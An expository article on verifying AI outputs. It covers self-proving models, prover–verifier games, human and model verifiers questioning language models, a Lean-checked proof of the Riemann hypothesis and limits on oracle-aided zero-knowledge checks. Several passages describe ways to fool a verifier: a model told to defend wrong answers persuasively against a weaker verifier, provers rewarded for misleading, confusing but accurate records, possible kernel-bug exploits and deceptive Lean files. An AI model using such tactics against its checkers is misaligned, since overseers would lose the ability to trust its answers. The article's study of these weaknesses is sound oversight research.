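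An equilibrium may not be a good outcome. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy secures the best result a player can guarantee. In other games, everyone may do badly at an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both confessing is therefore an equilibrium, although both would be better off if neither confessed.

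### What the certificates take for granted

All these certificates compare a plan only with a given set of options. The workshop's multipliers don't cover plans that include a third product. A client who knows that a model is within two points of the best cutoff still doesn't know whether a model that also used attendance records would be much better.

These proofs also need a given payoff function. The Korean tour is the shortest according to the table of walking times, but a walker who knows a shortcut missing from the map could beat it. If the workshop's profit figures leave out pollution, the proof that 11 is the maximum is still correct, but the plan may be bad. Someone has to decide what should count, which is harder when payoffs depend on human values.

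The payoffs must also stay the same after the verifier has checked them. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies an opponent that learns from practice games. A strategy might win 100 of these and then fail because the opponent has just worked out how to beat it. If the player uses only the results to decide when to stop practising, the opponent, which sees the same results, can change its play at exactly that moment. Lyu and Xu prove that no such stopping rule can reliably avoid bad strategies and still select good ones.

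## AI models that must convince a verifier of each answer

The protocols in the previous section measure a learned model's average loss, but someone who asks a model one question needs to know whether that particular answer is right. A model that scores 90 per cent on algebra tests may still get that question wrong, and its explanation may sound just as persuasive when it does. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training the model as a prover that gives an answer and then convinces a verifier that the answer is correct.

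### Self-proving models

The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for one kind of question. They prove that its soundness error is at most s for every question of that kind. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training, so a user could switch to another developer's model and keep the same protection.

The guarantee about the model itself holds only on average. Suppose questions come at random from some distribution, such as the questions people usually ask. A model is β-self-proving if, with probability at least β, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier to accept it. Gozon and Tian give a short proof that bounds how often such a model is right. The verifier accepts at least a fraction β of the answers, and wrong answers that it accepts make up at most a fraction s, so the model must be right at least β − s of the time.

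If people start asking unusual questions, the model may fail to prove many of its answers, but the verifier still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159, it is 53. To prove this, the model supplies two whole numbers called Bézout coefficients, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks.

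1. It confirms that 53 divides both numbers. This holds because 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53.
2. It multiplies 212 by 1 and 159 by −1, adds the results and confirms that the total is 53.

The second check rules out a larger common divisor, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53. If the model answered 51, it would fail the first check. If it answered 1, it would pass the first, but no coefficients would pass the second, because every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

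The verifier uses no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer, so the coefficients are an ordinary witness. They also partly explain the answer to the user by showing why nothing larger than 53 can divide both numbers. The task doesn't require a language model, because Euclid's algorithm quickly finds both the divisor and the coefficients. The experiment tests whether a model can learn to supply proofs.

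Amit and colleagues trained a small language model of 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce exchanges in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. This method needs no honest prover, but the model must already be able to convince the verifier some of the time. A third method adds the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the transcripts. The model learns to write these steps first, and a simple program removes them before the verifier receives the proof.

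| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A model that is nearly always right can still often fail to prove its answers. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7 per cent of the model's answers, although only 1.2 per cent were wrong. About 97 per cent of the rejected answers were right, so a rejection was only weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

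Training runs that used intermediate steps were also faster, taking about 75 minutes each, while the single run with verifier feedback took more than a month. The models could prove some answers that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their training examples showed, which suggests that they had learned more than how to copy those steps.

For harder problems, an honest prover may be too slow to produce many transcripts. A training program can instead start from the proof and work back to the question. For example, it can multiply some prime numbers together, add 1 and test whether the result, p, is prime. If it is, the program has a large prime p and the factors of p − 1, which would be hard to find from p alone. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to the program that made the examples instead of a general method.

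So far, each kind of question needs its own verifier and its own trained model. The theorem that IP equals PSPACE provides verifiers for a vast range of questions, but Gozon and Tian point out that the proofs these verifiers check consist of polynomial coefficients, which look nothing like the text language models learn from. Many everyday questions are also too ambiguous for a program to check.

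AI developers now widely use a related training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of their own method. In common versions, a program compares the model's answers with known correct ones during training. This can make the model more accurate, but it doesn't give users a proof that its answer to a new question is correct.

### Training the verifier as well

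Nobody knows how to write a sound verifier for some tasks, such as deciding whether a program matches an English description. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover–verifier games, in which the prover and the verifier are both neural networks that learn by playing against each other. The prover sends one message and is trained to get the verifier to accept a claim, while the verifier is trained to judge the claim correctly.

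In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used these games to make language models' solutions easier for people to follow. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) report in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that during the training the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that people with limited time also found the solutions easier to check.

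A game between a prover and a verifier can reach an equilibrium that is useless as a proof system. Suppose most claims are false, the prover sends meaningless messages and the verifier rejects everything. Neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, yet the verifier never accepts a true claim. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) compares the possible orders of play for one-message proofs. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier only has to judge that prover's messages correctly, and a different prover may fool it. Equilibrium guarantees completeness and soundness only if the verifier commits to its rule first and the prover then looks for the best way to get the verifier to accept.

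Hammond and Adam-Day extended the games to several rounds, so that the verifier could ask questions. In the ideal version, the verifier commits to its strategy first and minimises its worst-case error over all inputs. They prove that the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. Reaching such an equilibrium in practice is much harder, and their experiments used simpler training.

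In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic, using a set of 10,000 graphs with about ten vertices each. Hammond and Adam-Day chose the graphs so that the verifier's network could not reach full accuracy alone. After learning to question the prover, the verifier classified nearly all of them correctly. The original one-message game gave no improvement, because its verifier can't ask questions. A simple strategy that works is for the verifier to pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for a similar vertex in the other. If the prover can find one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. This conclusion is weaker than the one supported by the protocol for telling two graphs apart, since non-isomorphic graphs can have many similar vertices.

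In the second experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day took two human-written Python solutions to each coding problem and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The best two, which improved accuracy by around 11 per cent, were the version with several rounds of questions and one that added a second prover unable to communicate with the first.

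Part of that improvement came from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone initially accepted too few programs, and training on its own correct guesses made this worse. Its accuracy rose a great deal when Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training. The same change had little effect on the average accuracy of the interactive protocols, but for all of them it reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in ten out of ten attempts.

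### Why a trained verifier has no worst-case guarantee

Training and testing expose the verifier to a limited number of statements and a few provers, but soundness has to hold for all of them. As with the hidden option among 100 million, random tests would probably miss a very rare message that makes the verifier accept a false claim, while a capable prover can search for it. The hand-written greatest-common-divisor verifier did not need to be tested on every false claim, because Bézout's identity covers all of them.

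Hammond and Adam-Day describe conditions under which good average performance on a large enough sample implies good worst-case performance. Roughly, the worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error anywhere, and a verifier with few errors on average must also do nearly as well as possible on its hardest examples. They note that these conditions do not always hold. Another option is to train the verifier against an adversary that looks for the inputs it gets most wrong, but the guarantee then depends on the adversary's ability to find them.

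They therefore caution that their methods do not guarantee safety. The training also rewards a powerful prover for misleading a weaker verifier, and a model that becomes good at this might also mislead people.

### When a fallible verifier still gets a bound

People can also question a language model directly, although they make mistakes that a simple program would not. Zhang and colleagues show how a person who makes such mistakes can still limit the chance of accepting a false claim. In their example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, including that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

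Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes such a check when the organiser makes no mistake. With 100 requirements, at least one of which fails, q is 0.99. Let c be the lowest probability that the organiser does the check correctly. In the worst case every mistake lets the claim pass, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The organiser multiplies the limits from successive rounds and rejects the schedule at the first failed check. If they accept only once the product is 5 per cent or less, the chance of ever accepting a schedule with a conflict is at most 5 per cent, however the model adapts its answers.

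If c is 0.9, each pass multiplies the limit by 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passes. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes are independent, would miss a given conflict 1 per cent of the time. A random check seldom finds an error when there is only one, as with an ordinary written proof.

A longer review is also more likely to contain a mistake that leads the organiser to reject a good schedule. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee only that a true claim will be accepted with at least the probability that every answer is adequate and every check is correct. With 332 checks and c at 0.9, that guaranteed probability is practically zero.

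Zhang and colleagues' matrix example works better because each check is much more informative. To test whether C is the product of matrices A and B, the reviewer picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. They assume that a human reviewer carries out each check correctly about 99 per cent of the time and that the model responds adequately 99 per cent of the time. With five checks, the reviewer then accepts a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a correct one at least 91.1 per cent of the time.

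If the same person multiplied the matrices directly and got it right 93.8 per cent of the time, the limit on false acceptance would be 6.2 per cent. These reliability figures are assumed, and direct multiplication would meet the same targets as the five checks if it were somewhat easier.

The reviewer can also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share of the questions remains random. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence. Condition c is the hardest to establish because it must hold after every possible conversation. A dishonest model might give accurate records but arrange them so confusingly that the reviewer misreads them. An average success rate from a trial with volunteers would not rule this out, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

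A language model could in principle be the verifier, but someone would still have to show that no prover could push its error rate above the stated limit.

### Where questioning worked and failed

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests the conversation used in interactive proofs, but without their guarantee, using existing language models as both prover and verifier. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest claim, and the conversation can last up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

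Zhang and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives their figures for how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. The last column corresponds to the soundness error, but only for the wrong answers that these provers happened to give.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
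|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

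On GPQA, the first two verifiers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Of the answers Haiku accepted, 93.5 per cent were right, compared with 51.1 per cent of the others. Of the answers the Gemini pair accepted, 97.3 per cent were right, but so were 90.7 per cent of those it didn't accept, so the pair's accuracy came mainly from the prover.

The size of the effect is uncertain even for one pair of models. Sedoc and colleagues had earlier reported that Haiku accepted 77 per cent of Sonnet's answers and that 84.2 per cent of these were right. They also asked Sonnet each question eight times and trusted its answer only when all eight agreed. This happened for 72 per cent of the questions, and 91.5 per cent of those answers were right, but the method took eight model calls instead of about three. The two methods missed different errors. When both accepted an answer, it was right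 96.3 per cent of the time.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. The stronger pair did better, but only 59 per cent of the answers it accepted were right.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6 per cent). It accepted 18 (9 per cent) when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted 15 per cent of Sonnet's honest mistakes, perhaps because those occurred on harder questions. The researchers tested only one model with two sets of instructions, so a better deceiver might succeed more often.

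### Proving which model gave the answer

A customer may want to know that an answer came from the model they paid for rather than a cheaper one. The provider can publish a commitment to the model's parameters, then use a succinct argument to show that this model produces this output from this input. Succinct arguments are short cryptographic proofs of the kind Kilian's protocol introduced. A zero-knowledge version keeps the parameters secret.

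Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is right. If a model outputs 51 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the provider can still prove that the model produced that answer, but the Bézout check will reject it. The Bézout check would accept 53 from any model, or from a lucky guess. A customer who knows that a model scores 90 per cent on a test can confirm that it produced their answer, but still has only that average score for judging whether the answer is right.

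Proving which model ran also takes far more computation than supplying a pair of coefficients, because the proof has to cover every step of the model's calculation.

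## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A small language model can prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 by supplying two whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 17 million lines long. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it only as Lean code. The mathematicians who maintain Lean's libraries certified it the next day, before anyone could explain it from beginning to end.

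Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. The function extends in a standard way to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given point can differ from the standard estimate, and the hypothesis gives the tightest possible limit on that difference.

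There were good reasons to doubt the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035. Alpöge's archive contained 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide a reader. A prose version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

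On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and Masullo agreed it was far from ready. Four days later, mathematicians were still working through the draft, although it was tiny compared with Alpöge's archive.

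### What the kernel checks

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which checks every step of a proof. Suppose a library contains the theorem that every prime above 2 is odd, and a proof applies it to 7. The proof must then show that 7 is prime and that 7 is greater than 2. If it instead shows that 7 is greater than 1, the kernel rejects the step. The kernel makes comparisons like this all the way down to the axioms. If the kernel itself works, mistakes by the person or AI system that wrote the proof can't get a false theorem accepted.

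Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before Alpöge's release. The questions are whether the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves the Lean version, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in the proof's favour.

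### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. This is true of the proof's steps, but the programs can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people have to read the statement to confirm that.

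Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. Accidentally making a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

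Alpöge used the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. It concerns every complex number s that meets three conditions:

- ζ(s) = 0.
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. This leaves out the trivial zeros, starting with −2 when n is 0.
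- s is not 1. Lean gives every function a value at every input, including 1, where the zeta function doesn't have one.

The claim is that every such s has real part ½.

A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll's project used the same theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would probably have been impossible if the definitions were badly wrong. As further evidence, Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Robin's inequality gives an upper limit on the sum of a number's divisors, for every number above 5,040. It doesn't mention the zeta function, so a reader who distrusts that definition can check this statement instead.

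Few major theorems have formal statements this easy to read. The AI company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

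### Whether the code proves that statement

Lean code can be correct and still prove something other than what readers expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

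An author could also mislead readers deliberately. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built six tiny deceptive files that all compile, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three change the meaning of something in the statement, and every kernel accepts them, so only a person reading the definitions would notice. Two rely on an extra axiom or an unfinished proof, which a list of the theorem's axioms shows. The last one avoids the kernel during compilation but fails when the kernel checks it afterward.

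To rule out altered definitions in Alpöge's archive, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the theorems without proving them and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that the archive proves exactly those statements. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the archive's 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

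Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author who could add axioms could simply assume the Riemann hypothesis. One of the three is a version of the axiom of choice, another makes statements that imply each other equal, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same. Four of the five main theorems concern the generalised hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, so they don't settle it for wider families of functions.

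### Whether the checkers could be wrong

Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so malicious code could interfere with the check. The checkers therefore worked on an export, a data file that contains the proof but can't run anything. Dozens of people compiled the archive and obtained the same export.

The kernel itself might have a bug. AI systems became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs that August. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Lean's developers recommend using several checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

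| Checker | How it differs | Result for the original proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official version | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written separately in Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written separately in Lean | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on steps |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
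| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same method | Accepted the export |

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the limits of con-leche's guarantee. A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still make it give a wrong answer. The Rust translation protects against this because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages. The proof that con-leche is sound also assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the soundness proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have hidden a mistake in con-leche.

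Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its soundness under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Readers don't have to take Claude's word for the result, and it would be a serious weakness if they did. Other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean, and Sutherland published the export with instructions for checking it. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the export.

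In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, also run with Claude Code, that found no errors. The slowest runs, in which the official kernel reads the whole export, had not finished by 22 November, a day after the certification. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, making it over 200 times shorter. Rubinstein ran six kernels on this version, including two forms of the official one, and all six accepted it within five hours.

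The last assumption is that Lean's logic is consistent, since an inconsistent logic can prove anything. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that mathematicians can translate a close relative of this logic into ordinary set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in ordinary set theory would undermine most of modern mathematics, not only this proof.

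### How this differs from an interactive proof

The export is an ordinary witness, and the kernels read all 61.6 gigabytes of it, or about 490 billion bits. Håstad's test would need to read only 60 bits of a suitably encoded version, with a small chance of error. Succinct arguments could one day make rechecking much faster, but they currently work only for far smaller Lean proofs.

A kernel reads the whole proof and makes no random choices, so an unlucky run can't make it accept a false theorem, and Hamami's objection to counting the result of a random test as knowledge doesn't apply. The remaining doubt is about bugs and definitions. Extra rounds of the graph protocol make a lie less likely to succeed, but running the same kernel again would only repeat any mistake it had made. Using a different kernel helps, but nobody can calculate by how much, because separately written programs may be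 based on the same misunderstanding.

To fool a kernel, a cheating prover would need to find a bug, whereas in the graph protocol it has to be lucky and can't improve its chances by thinking harder. Once it found a bug, it could succeed every time. A very capable AI system might be better at finding bugs than the people who wrote the kernel. The proofs about con-leche and con-ron are therefore more valuable than another unverified checker, because they rule out whole classes of bugs in advance.

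The Lean code contains every step of the argument, unlike the transcript of a zero-knowledge proof. Someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true can look for the reasons in the code, though finding them may take a long time.

### What mathematicians have learned from the proof so far

Maier traces the argument back to Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials with repeated zeros, such as (x − 1)³, which has a triple zero at 1. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at every point in a set, the set can have at most 100 points. Repeated zeros therefore limit the number of solutions an equation can have.

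Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros. Claude's main idea was to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length is about the square root of the length of the sum over primes it controls, so a sum over primes up to a million takes about 1,000 lifts.

Bartosz Naskręcki's guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three parts. The first uses these chains to show that a certain combination of sums over primes never rises much above √x over some very long ranges of x. The second shows that a zero with real part above ½ would contradict this limit. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function that pairs each nontrivial zero on one side of the line with real part ½ with a zero on the other side, so ruling out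 zeros to the right also rules out nontrivial zeros to the left.

The second and third parts use fairly familiar methods, and the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the limit on the sums, but only reduces that limit to 13 further claims, none of which it fully proves. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation, also without proving the key estimate. Twelve days after the release, these accounts explained how to finish the proof but still depended on the Lean code for its hardest step.

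Nobody yet knows how useful the new ideas will be. According to Williams, Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, thinks this proof drew on an unusually wide range of existing fields and needed no new kind of mathematics. But Zador is not a mathematician and relied on an automatic analysis of the code. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

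Another major result was easier to simplify. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean proof. The hypothesis was about formulas made of conditions that each require at least one of three terms to be true. It said that any method of deciding whether such a formula has a solution must, in the worst case, take time exponential in the number of variables, n. A method that takes about 2^√n steps, for example, would refute it but still be slower than any polynomial-time method, so P and NP could still differ. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Both results came with formal proofs, so formal checking alone doesn't determine how quickly people can understand a result.

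### Whether solving the problem is enough

Two months before Alpöge's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

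The reaction to Alpöge's proof partly supports them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press much the same. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math* (Golden, 2026) reports that he thought a proof that passed the computer's check would very probably be satisfactory, but that he did not yet understand it and would "have to do the work". On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

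Not all mathematicians put understanding first. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, and the formal proof took about 20 years of human work. He wrote in October that the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science matter most. By this standard, the certification immediately achieved a great deal. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and people can use them without understanding the proof.

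The two goals can conflict if mathematicians give all the credit to whoever solves a problem first. McBurnett quotes a summer 2026 lecture in which Tao, one of the medallists behind the declaration, called for less emphasis on producing proofs and more on explaining them. He wanted each result to receive "its right proof rather than its first proof". Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

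### What a proof about software covers

The formal theorem answers what mathematicians wanted to know, which is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Software users usually want more than any one theorem can give them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs about 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

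One of the proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error, provided that they run as a single thread and the input is no larger than a set size. Within those limits the guarantee covers every possible input, which no amount of ordinary testing could achieve. The proof covers only memory errors, so a program that always gave the wrong answer could still satisfy the theorem.

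## A claim that depends on a laboratory test

A proof about a program can cover every possible input because the program's text determines what it does, but whether a new molecule binds to a protein has to be tested. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an AI system that designs a drug candidate and claims it has certain properties. A prospective partner wants evidence before investing, usually from an assay, a laboratory experiment that measures a property such as binding or toxicity. The partner needs a sample to run its own assay, but a chemist could analyse the sample and recover the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret.

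The partner wants to check the claim quickly, and the molecule's owner wants to keep the structure secret. In general, neither is possible unless someone the partner trusts vouches for the results.

### The assay as a black box

Complexity theorists can model the assay as an oracle, which a computation can query but not inspect. A query consists of a molecule's structure and the name of a test, and the oracle returns the result. A public program, D, takes the secret molecule and its claimed properties, queries the oracle, and accepts if the results match the claim. D's computation is called oracle-aided, and the prover claims to have a molecule that makes D accept. The same model applies when an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The secret is then the employee's medical records, and the oracle is a physician who answers questions about them.

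Sum-check cannot handle such a program, because it starts by turning a formula into a polynomial, and an assay has no formula. The assay's results do determine a polynomial, but the verifier must compute its value at a random point, which generally requires every result. For an oracle f with two-bit inputs, the simplest such polynomial has the value 2f(0,0) − 3f(0,1) − 4f(1,0) + 6f(1,1) at the point (2, 3). If each molecule has a 100-bit description, the verifier would need 2¹⁰⁰ test results. The laboratory can't measure the value directly, because no molecule's description contains a 2 or a 3 in place of a bit.

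The same obstacle comes up one step earlier with the PCP theorem, because its proof requires an equation for each gate of a circuit and nobody has an equation for the assay.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that the equality fails for almost every oracle. Its example is the claim that an oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of n-bit questions. A machine with polynomial memory can settle this by asking every question and remembering only whether the count so far is odd. But changing a single answer makes a true claim false. A verifier that asks a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit questions will almost certainly miss the one whose answer changed, so a prover that could convince it before the change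 could also do so afterwards.

*Algebrization* shows that IP = PSPACE still holds relative to an oracle if the verifier can also query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that any database has such an extension, and their protocol needs only one query to it. The owner of a database can compute the extension from the full table, but a laboratory would first have to test every possible molecule to produce that table.

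### One changed answer

In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no protocol allows fast checking of every oracle-aided computation. Suppose a manufacturer claims that all 1,000 batches of a drug pass a purity test, but batch 613 fails. A cheating prover can proceed as follows.

1. It runs the honest prover's program.
2. When the program asks for the result of batch 613, the cheating prover supplies a pass. It answers every other query truthfully.
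3. It sends the verifier whatever messages the program produces.

An honest prover would send exactly these messages if batch 613 had passed, and in that case the verifier would have to accept. The verifier can detect the difference only by testing batch 613. If it tests 100 batches at random, it misses the bad one 90 per cent of the time.

Asking the prover more questions doesn't help, because the program's answers are all consistent with the made-up result. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either, since this kind of cheating takes almost no extra work. A PCP makes one false step in a computation show up almost everywhere in the proof, but here the prover would be encoding a correct computation that starts from a false result.

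Barbara and colleagues show that, for computations that take t steps, the number of queries the verifier makes can't in general grow more slowly than t. They also prove a limit on the length of the prover's messages when it has a secret witness. Suppose the witness has 1,000 bits but the prover sends only 100. For any fixed coin tosses, a verifier that makes a million queries can query at most 2¹²⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates across all the messages the prover could send. A cheating prover can therefore pretend that one of the other candidates is a witness, with almost no risk of discovery.

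These limits need not apply to conclusions that would hold even if a few answers were wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on this exception, which matters for the contract in the next section.

### Why the molecule cannot stay secret

A partner might accept slow checking if it kept the molecule secret. But Chiesa and colleagues proved that a verifier can't check every such claim in zero knowledge, even if it runs for as long as D itself, or much longer.

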